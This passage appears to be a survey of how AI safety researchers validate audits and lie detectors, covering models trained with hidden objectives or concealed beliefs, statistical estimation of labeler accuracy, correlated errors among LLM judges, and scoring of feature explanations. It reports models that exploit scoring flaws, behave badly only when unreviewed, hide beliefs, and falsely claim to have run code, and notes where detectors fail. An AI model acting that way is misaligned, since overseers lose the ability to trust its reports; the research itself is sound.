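Alignment researchers can build a test case with a known label by training a model to have a particular hidden behavior. Such a model is often called a model organism. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which did not, had much less access to the model and its training data. The study showed that such an audit can work, but it tested only one model, so it can't establish how often audits would succeed.

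*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses many more models than earlier work. It has 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behavior. An automated investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Models that learned the behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to disclose it also made auditing harder. A success rate on such a benchmark therefore depends on the training method as well as the auditor, and it isn't clear which method best resembles how a model would pick up a bad behavior by accident.

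An attempt to plant a behavior in a model may also fail. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to have. Without this check, researchers would have blamed the detection method for missing behaviors that were barely there. As with the light-tagged neurons, though, the method may do worse on faint cases than on the clear ones kept for the test.

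Kane and colleagues tested a new way to find hidden behaviors in models. They trained a model on open examples of a behavior but let training change only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the behavior should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

Researchers made five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaved badly, for example by ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten prompting tricks drew out the bad behavior equally often from both. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behavior showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs.

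They also tried the method without the well-behaved partners, by training each of the five models on all five behaviors to see which it learned best. This identified the right behavior for four of them. None of the models learned laziness (doing only some of the items on a list) well under these conditions, including the one that was secretly lazy. The planted cases were useful because they showed that if an auditor used this method on a new model and found no laziness, that would be little evidence that the model wasn't lazy.

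### Labels for lie detectors

Lies are harder to plant because the label depends on what the model believes. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, and the method they choose affects how to interpret their detectors' scores.

Liars' Bench collects lies from models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. According to EleutherAI's description, a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the detectors tested on Liars' Bench performed close to chance in many settings. Some of the labels are debatable. In one answer, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now answer deceptively, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The rule counts this as a lie, even though the model's explanation and announcement make it unlikely to deceive anyone.

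The lie-detection contest that EleutherAI's team entered used the same definition with two sets of test conversations. Its main score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest baseline, an LLM judge that read the conversation, averaged 0.96 on one set and scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other. Someone who saw only the first set might have thought that lie detection was nearly solved.

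A judge may also score well without detecting the lie. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same reply, which apologized for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the questions the model had answered correctly, but its wording never changed, so judges had only the questions to tell the false replies from the true ones. Three judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

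The judges probably guess whether Gemma can answer a question from whether they can answer it themselves. One judge's ability to answer the question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, better than any judge's verdict did. This clue is legitimate for trivia, but it would not help if a model were hiding information that only it had, which is probably the more worrying case.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 answers in 12 settings by looking for contradictions between neutral and pressured answers, which GPT-5 then reviewed. They trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies using half of the lie types. The AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. The detectors seemed to work on new lies that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on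 one kind of false claim of inability also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess, while detectors trained on factual lies did not catch lies told in role-play.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any special training, measured against labels from GPT-5. When one of the researchers labeled 65 transcripts by hand, GPT-5 agreed with her on about 82% of them, with agreement ranging from 60% for games to 100% for flattery. Qwen's score is therefore strong evidence that it ranks transcripts much as GPT-5 does, but weaker evidence that either model can recognize a lie.

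Cooney and colleagues tried to make sure that their test models held the beliefs they concealed. They trained 13 models to reason openly about something and then conceal it in their answers. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb and explains in its reasoning that it did so because of the user's gender. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The translation is evidence of the belief because the model acts on it in a task that doesn't mention the user's gender.

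Detectors that look at a model's internal activity or at the probabilities of its answers had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models that lie because a prompt tells them to. On the 13 trained models, they fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. An LLM judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the beliefs they denied, which favored that judge. The researchers point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test set of this kind can therefore include only lies that some method can catch.

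### Measuring the realism gap

Constructed test cases always differ from natural ones, but many of the differences are harmless. A difference matters if it changes how often the labeler makes mistakes or what kinds of mistakes it makes.

Where researchers have a few natural items with known labels, they can compare the errors on those items with the errors on constructed ones. Magland and colleagues found that on paired recordings, most spike sorters had much lower precision than recall, meaning they added false spikes more than they missed real ones. On simulated recordings, recall was often the lower of the two. They take this as a sign that the simulations don't yet reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real brains. A laboratory that relied on simulations alone might guard against the wrong kind of error. Comparing average accuracy could miss this problem, because the averages can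 match even when the kinds of error differ.

Another approach is to change one suspected difference at a time. Garcia and colleagues worried that their simulated neurons fired too slowly and too independently, so they made nine versions, combining three firing rates with three levels of correlation. The sorters' performance changed little, so those two differences probably don't matter for that test.

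Cooney and colleagues similarly instructed ordinary models to conceal the user's gender, as their trained models do. Two of the detectors that failed on the trained models also failed on the instructed ones, so training did not cause their failure. A third detector, which reads the model's internal activity after the model is asked whether it lied, worked well on the instructed models but badly on the trained ones. For that detector, a good score on instructed lies is a poor guide to performance on trained ones.

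If researchers can't tell which differences matter, they can hold out entire categories of constructed test cases, as Hopkins and colleagues did with half of their lie types. The score of 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types is a better estimate of performance on natural lies than the 0.95 on familiar types. It may still be too high, since the same team made all the types using similar methods.

The most direct test is to try a method on behaviors nobody planted. Kane and colleagues used two that other researchers had found in released models. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen made false claims about code at 64% of the level it showed after full training. The figure was 0% for lashing out at the user and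 for recommending hard drugs. The method can therefore detect more than the traces left by deliberate planting.

These natural labels are less certain than planted ones. A large search found no prompts that made Qwen lash out or recommend drugs, but such prompts may exist. False claims about code may also be easier to learn than anger, and comparing each behavior with its own level after full training only partly corrects for this. The Gemma test handles this problem better because it compares different models on the same behavior. Gemma recovered its full level of distress when the researchers trained 15% to 25% of the parameters, and two other models, which don't normally show distress, did not.

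Safety researchers worry most about deception by a highly capable model pursuing its own goals, but they have no confirmed natural examples of it to compare test cases with. Cooney and colleagues describe a common substitute, in which one team builds models whose lies are hard to detect and another team tries to catch them. A detector that fails this test is not ready for serious use, but even one that passes could miss a kind of lie the first team didn't think of.

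## Estimating accuracy from disagreement among labelers

When researchers have no verified items and can't build convincing ones, they can still get some information about how often each labeler is wrong by comparing several labelers' answers on the same items. If two judges nearly always agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably the least accurate, unless the other two agree because they make the same mistakes. Statisticians have turned this reasoning into methods for estimating sensitivity, specificity and prevalence without any verified labels. The accuracy of these estimates depends mostly on whether labelers make the same mistakes.

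*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a procedure for estimating error rates in patient records when the true answers are unavailable. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery (recounted in Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*). The procedure starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and measures each labeler's error rates against them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is positive, giving more weight to labelers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a latent class model because it assumes that each item belongs to an unobserved class.

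The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose that positive and negative items are equally common. One labeler, who is right 95% of the time, labels an item positive, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, label it negative. The odds that the item is positive are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)², or about 8 to 1, even though the majority labeled it negative.

### Why three labelers are needed

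A single labeler's flag rate gives one number for three unknowns. Adding a second labeler raises the number of unknowns to five and divides the items into four groups, depending on whether both labelers, only the first, only the second, or neither flagged them. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Three labelers produce eight groups, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, so Walter and Irwig give three labelers as the minimum. Four labelers give fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, and researchers can use the six extra numbers to test whether the model fits.

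Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two labelers. They apply both labelers to two groups of people in which the condition has different prevalences, and assume that each labeler's error rates are the same in both groups. Each group supplies three numbers, so the total matches the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences).

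Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Hui and Walter compared these miss rates with an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, in which the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The similarity is reassuring, since that study would still have counted a patient whom both tests missed as a miss. But the comparison doesn't check the false positives, and Hui and Walter say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, which makes two skin tests a less obvious choice.

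Even with enough equations, the estimates can be too imprecise to be useful. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes applying this method to 411 criminal trials for burglary and auto theft, in which the judge also reported the verdict they would have given. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent people was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

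An alignment researcher could try the same design with two LLM judges and two batches of transcripts, one from models trained to deceive and one from ordinary models. But if trained deception is easier to spot than deception that arises without such training, the judges' sensitivity differs between the batches and the calculation is invalid.

### The calculation for yes-or-no labels

The three-labeler case is simple enough to solve by hand. Let p be the prevalence, s a labeler's sensitivity, and f its false-positive rate (one minus specificity). Let J = s − f, or equivalently sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that flags positive and negative items at the same rate.

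The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label of an item is known, one labeler's mistakes say nothing about another's. Under that assumption, the share of items that labelers i and j both flag is

p × sᵢ × sⱼ + (1 − p) × fᵢ × fⱼ

The covariance of their labels is this share minus the share they would both flag if their labels were unrelated, which is the product of their separate flag rates. After multiplying out, most of the terms cancel, leaving

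covariance of i and j = p(1 − p) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

Two labelers therefore agree more than chance would predict only to the extent that both track the true label. With three labelers there are three covariances. Multiplying the two that involve labeler 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't removes J₂ and J₃:

J₁² = (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃) / (cov₂₃ × p(1 − p))

As an invented example, take three labelers who are right 85%, 80% and 75% of the time on both positive and negative items, so that J is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose that the researcher knows that 30% of the items are positive, which makes p(1 − p) equal to 0.21. The covariances are 0.21 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0882 for labelers 1 and 2, 0.0735 for labelers 1 and 3, and 0.063 for labelers 2 and 3. A researcher who saw only the labels could calculate these three numbers, and would then find

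J₁ = √(0.0882 × 0.0735 / (0.063 × 0.21)) = 0.7

The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two labelers. We can then use each labeler's flag rate to calculate its sensitivity and specificity separately. Labeler 1 flags 36% of the items, so its sensitivity is 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 85%, which is the correct value.

When the prevalence is unknown, it has to come from the one number not used so far, how often all three labelers flag the same item. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the formula. They divide a measure of the three-way association by the square root of the product of the three covariances. Under conditional independence, the result, V, depends only on prevalence:

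V = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

In the example, V is 0.87, which gives a prevalence of 30%. The biostatisticians Pepe and Janes admit they have no intuitive explanation for why this works. There is always a second, mirror-image solution, here with a prevalence of 70% and three labelers who are worse than chance. The researcher can't rule this out from the labels, so has to assume that the labelers are better than chance.

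### When labelers share mistakes

Now suppose that labelers 2 and 3 tend to be wrong on the same items. They are wrong on 20% and 25% of items, so if their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 5%. Suppose they are both wrong on 8% instead. Each is as accurate as before, but the covariance between their labels rises by 0.03, from 0.063 to 0.093.

| Labeler | True J | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if labelers 2 and 3 share mistakes |
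|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The best labeler now appears to be the worst. The formula attributes all agreement to accuracy, so when labelers 2 and 3 agree on wrong answers, their estimated accuracy rises and labeler 1's falls. If the researcher also has to estimate the prevalence, the estimate is 33% and the order of the labelers is equally wrong. The researcher can't detect the error from these data, because seven unknowns can fit seven numbers exactly whether or not the assumption is true.

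This may have happened in one of Walter and Irwig's examples. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. According to the model, reader 2 missed 36% of cases, while readers 1 and 3 missed 24% and 25%. Reader 2 also had more than three times as many false positives. Walter and Irwig point out that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors. The published counts give a covariance of 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3, and about 0.023 for each of the other pairs. If shared mistakes account for just a fifth of the larger figure, equivalent to about nine of the 53 men whom readers 1 and 3 both flagged, all three readers have about the same J.

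Pepe and Janes checked the latent class model on data from three hearing tests of 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. They fitted the model without using the true status, then compared the results against it.

| Test | Sensitivity, estimated | Sensitivity, true | Specificity, estimated | Specificity, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 62% | 87% | 64% |
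| 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

The model made all three tests look much more accurate than they were, because they tended to fail on the same people. The estimated prevalence of impaired hearing was 54%, but the true value was 42%. The probabilities for individuals were further off. For the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests, the estimated probability of impaired hearing was 99%, but only 63% had it. For the 162 who tested negative on all three, the estimated probability was under 1%, but 23% had it.

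Pepe and Janes explain that tests often share errors because cases differ in severity, and mild cases are harder for every test to detect than severe ones. LLM judges looking for deception are likely to share errors too, since some lies are subtler than others.

Spencer explains more generally what goes wrong. The model sorts items into two classes so that the labelers' answers are independent within each class, but these may not be the classes the researcher had in mind. Suppose the labelers flag 5% of the items in the model's "negative" class and 90% of those in its "positive" class. If a tenth of the truly negative items end up in the model's positive class, the real false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%, although the model's estimate is 5%. Mixing the classes can only raise the error rate, so the model's estimates are lower limits. Spencer builds on a proof by Uebersax,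 which requires that the labelers are better than chance and that their answers depend on the true label only through the model's class. The second condition fails when only some of the labelers share mistakes, which is why labeler 1 in the invented example looked worse than it was.

The model's classes may not match the truth, as one of Spencer's examples shows. Other researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions, then looked up their records. The model estimated that the question "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F' for a class?" missed 2% of the people who had received one, but the records showed that it missed 26%. For a question about the graduates' worst grade, the model estimated 1% and the records showed 25%. People who forget or hide a bad grade probably do so each time they are asked, so the model's positive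 class was closer to "people who will admit to a bad grade" than to people who received one.

Adding labelers lets the researcher include shared errors in the model, but the researcher has to specify their form. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice biases the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not reveal which choice is wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review for researchers who study the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, defines "few" as about ten or fewer. Pepe and Janes conclude that nobody should endorse the results of such models as scientific. That seems too harsh for cases like the tuberculosis tests, where an outside check supported the estimates, but it is fair for three labelers whose errors nobody has examined. A later study by Albert and Dodd, summarized by the US medical research agency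 NIH, found that true labels for even a small percentage of cases largely remove the problem.

Without true labels, the best evidence about shared errors comes from knowing how the labelers work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using this knowledge to decide in advance which tests are likely to err together. Two medical tests may do so if they measure the same substance. Language models train on overlapping text with similar methods, so any of them may share errors.

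### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using questions with known answers from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

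On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. Accurate models also did so, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between them.

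Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and people choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and such cases make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. The reason for the agreement matters when deciding whether the models are at fault, but not for the latent class calculation, because any shared departure from the reference answer breaks the assumption.

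### Nine judges and two effective votes

Many developers have several LLM judges vote, hoping the judges' mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items has labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference.

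Kohli summarizes the overlap between the judges' errors with a formula from survey research, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers and therefore count for less than the same number of strangers:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. For the nine judges φ was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this only toward a limit of 1 / φ, or about 2.6.

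The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated panels in which each judge kept its own error rates for each label and level of difficulty but erred independently of the others. Those panels were right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The real panel's unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time.

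Obvious remedies such as rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or making the models' output more random left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Using only one judge from each company didn't help either. The highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

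Dawid and Skene's method didn't help on this dataset either. It labeled 70.7% of the items correctly, slightly fewer than a plain majority vote. This is roughly what one would expect from the three-labeler example, since the method gives extra weight to judges that agree with one another, and these judges often agreed on wrong answers. The method did better on AlphaNLI, a dataset in which the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. The best single judge reached 91.2%, but someone without reference labels wouldn't know which judge that was.

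"Two effective votes" means that averaging the nine judges' errors reduces random variation about as much as averaging the errors of two independent judges would. It doesn't mean that any two of the judges could replace the panel. Nine is also too high a baseline for the judges' 2.2 effective votes. Kohli applied the same formula to simulated panels of ten people, drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 available. These draws are independent for any given item, but the panels had only 5.8 effective votes because people are more likely to depart from the majority on some items than on others. For a panel of nine, that works out to about 5.5, which is a fairer baseline, and the LLM judges are still far below it.

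### Shared errors on ambiguous items

All these figures count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority of the 100 people, and on many items that majority is narrow. In the three datasets Kohli took from the same collection, 28 of the 3,000 items had ties, such as 49 people for "neutral", 49 for "contradiction" and two for "entailment". Which tied label became the official one was an accident of the dataset's software. If all nine judges choose the other tied label, the formula records nine shared errors, even though just as many people chose that label as the official one.

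Ties are too rare to affect the results much, but near-ties are common. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people chose the judges' "wrong" answer. As in the forced-choice problem, the judges may simply have broken near-ties in the same direction.

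Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the judges' shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, only a little more than overall. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, which asks judges to pick the better of two answers and has a fixed correct choice for each pair. The panel had 1.99 effective votes there, so the judges share errors even on questions with definite answers.

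The correlation between judges is well established, but the 22-point gap on MNLI between the panel's accuracy and the 94% predicted for independent judges probably overstates how many real mistakes the correlation causes. On RewardBench, the gap was seven points, with the panel right 92.7% of the time and independent judges predicted to reach 99.5%. The gap is smaller partly because the judges were more accurate to begin with. But the 94% prediction for MNLI also assumes that the majority label is correct on every item, including those where people split almost evenly. Matching the majority 94% of the time on such items would require predicting the outcome of a close vote, which is a different skill from understanding the sentences.

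### Thirty-two judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares the panel with the full spread of human answers rather than with the majority label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel should split its votes in roughly those proportions. The study used 32 models from ten companies, including more recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection of human labels.

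They ask how many randomly chosen people would come as close to the full human split as the panel does:

equivalent number of people = d / e

Here d is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different labels, and e is the average squared distance between the panel's vote shares and human vote shares. For a group of m random people, e is d / m on average, so d / e gives m. On MNLI, d is 0.454 and e is 0.197, so the 32 judges together match human vote shares about as closely as 2.3 random people would. These items are contested, since two people would agree on only 55% of them.

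Another measure is how varied the judges' departures from the human split are, regardless of size. The table gives both measures, along with Kohli's. The SNLI dataset has the same task as MNLI.

| Measure for the 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting departures from the majority label as errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Equivalent number of people, by closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
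| Equivalent number of people, by variety of departures | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

Accounting for human disagreement makes the panel look better, but 32 judges are still worth fewer than four people at reproducing the human answers. Li and colleagues estimate that another 32 similar judges would add at most about 0.1 of a person. The measure of variety is higher because it ignores the size of the departures, so a judge that is badly wrong in an unusual way can raise it while making the panel's answers worse.

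The results also suggest that newer models may be more alike in their errors. By Kohli's formula, 1.97 effective votes from 32 judges corresponds to an average correlation of 0.49 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges. The larger panel includes several models from most of the companies, which may account for some of the increase.

Choosing different judges helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and tried every panel that replaced one or two of them. They tested both panel sizes on the three datasets above and on a set of online comments rated for toxicity, for eight cases in all. In every case, they found a more accurate panel that also scored 25% to 56% better on the measure of variety and 11% to 33% better on the measure of closeness to the human split. The models swapped in had ranked between 15th and 32nd for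 individual accuracy, and those swapped out between first and sixth. The top models had largely given the same labels, so removing one of them did little harm, and adding a weaker model with different errors more than made up for it.

The gains in accuracy were small, from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because Li and colleagues chose each panel from thousands of candidates and tested it on the same items they had used to choose it. Choosing a panel this way also requires reference labels. A researcher who has them for a few hundred items could use them to pick the panel, but should test it on other items.

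### Ranking models without reference labels

Often a researcher doesn't need to know how accurate two models are, only which is better. This requires weaker assumptions. In the three-labeler calculation, the prevalence cancels out when one compares how two labelers covary with a third:

J₁ / J₂ = cov₁₃ / cov₂₃

Labeler 3 is the outsider, and its errors must be unrelated to those of the two labelers being compared. Those two may share errors with each other, because their covariance doesn't appear in the formula. In the example where labelers 2 and 3 shared a blind spot, comparing them with labeler 1 as the outsider gives 0.0882 / 0.0735, or 1.2, which is the correct ratio of 0.6 to 0.5. Using labeler 3 to compare labelers 1 and 2 gives 0.0735 / 0.093, or 0.79, which wrongly ranks labeler 2 above labeler 1.

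The outsider only has to be better than chance, although a weak one requires more items to give a stable answer. This makes a person, or a method that doesn't use a language model, a better choice than a third chatbot. If the outsider shares errors equally with the two labelers being compared, the method still ranks them correctly but understates the gap between them. The method also assumes that each item has a right answer and that everyone applies the same definition. It ranks labelers by J, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so if only 2% of transcripts are deceptive, the labeler with the higher J may have the lower overall accuracy.

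With a second outsider, the researcher can calculate the ratio twice. Suppose a fourth labeler has a J of 0.4 and makes independent errors. The ratio for labelers 1 and 2 is 1.17 when calculated with labeler 4 and 0.79 with labeler 3, so at least one of the outsiders must share errors with a contestant. Matching ratios are weaker evidence that errors are independent, because every outsider will also give the same ratio if all the labelers are measuring the same wrong thing, as the questions about bad grades did.

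A more common shortcut is to treat one strong model's answers as the answer key and rank other models by how often they match it. Kim and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard questions, where they could compare the scores with true accuracy. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. If the judges' errors had been unrelated to those of the models they scored, nearly all models would have scored too low, because a judge would have marked some right answers wrong but rarely marked wrong answers right.

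An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A judge answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and marks a model's answer right when it matches its own. Model A is right on 60% of the questions, is wrong wherever the judge is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of those questions. The judge therefore marks it right on 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 72%, of the questions. Model B is right on 70%, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The judge marks it right on 0.8 × 70%, plus about 2% where both happen to choose the same wrong answer, or 58% in total. The less accurate model thus scores 14 points higher. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against some questions with known answers, since a correction that suits one model may be wrong for another.

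## Testing explanations of a network's features against null cases

Researchers can test an explanation of a network's feature without a correct explanation to compare it with, because the explanation predicts when the feature will be active. If a feature responds to words about going back, it should be active on "retreat" and inactive on "pizza", and researchers can measure its activity exactly. It is harder to know what counts as a good score for how well the predictions match the activity, but null cases help. If a random network's features or a shuffled explanation score nearly as well, the original score is much weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems.

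### From activity to explanation

The usual pipeline has three steps. In the first, researchers run a large amount of text through the network and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features were never active when the text was split into 256-token pieces, so there were no examples to base an explanation on. With 1,024-token pieces, this fell to 5%.

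An "explainer" model then reads some of the texts on which a feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation of the feature. An explainer that sees only the texts with the strongest activity tends to write a specific explanation that fails on weaker cases, while one that sees the full range may write an explanation too broad to be useful.

Finally, a "scorer" model reads the explanation and a new set of texts, and predicts where the feature is active. The explanation score measures how well those predictions match the recorded activity.

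### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. The scorer predicts a level of activity for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

Here aₜ is the real activity on token t, sₜ is the predicted activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all test texts. A score of 1 means predicted and real activity rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

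EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and the test texts are "Please don't stop now" and "The bus stop closed". The feature's real activity is 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words, while the scorer predicts 10 for both uses of "stop" and 0 elsewhere, so the correlation is 0.65. If the second text had been "The bus was late", the correlation would have been 1, even though the explanation would have been just as wrong.

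Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads a text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A common score for both is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected)

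Suppose a test has 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones, and the scorer accepts 18 active texts and rejects 3 inactive ones. The scorer's balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.75. A scorer that accepted every text would get 0.50, the score expected by chance.

Detection is easier to pass than fuzzing, because the scorer can be right about a text without knowing which word matters. Fuzzing can score an explanation too highly if it names the right word but leaves out the context the word has to appear in. For both tests, researchers must deliberately include texts that activate the feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that if a feature is active on only 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of texts may contain no active ones, which leaves the explanation untested.

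Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with an open model costs about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper tests did about as well as simulation or better by this measure.

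### High scores for wrong explanations

The "stop" example matters in practice because simulation tests are often small. OpenAI scored a neuron's explanation on five of the passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. If 1% of passages contain "stop" in some other context, the five random passages will include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the random passages would provide no evidence against the overly broad explanation.

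*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests for such errors directly. The researchers took 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, a level fewer than 1% of neurons reach. For each explanation, they had a language model list words that it covers and put them in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron.

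The neurons responded to 64% of the words that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words that the neurons responded to. One neuron, supposedly for "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Another, for "four-digit years", responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

This test is stricter than OpenAI's because it counts any activity above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. But someone who reads the explanation "days of the week" would expect it to include Thursday. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, though, which weakens this evidence against simulation.

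### Scoring without the explanation

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a shortcut in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features.

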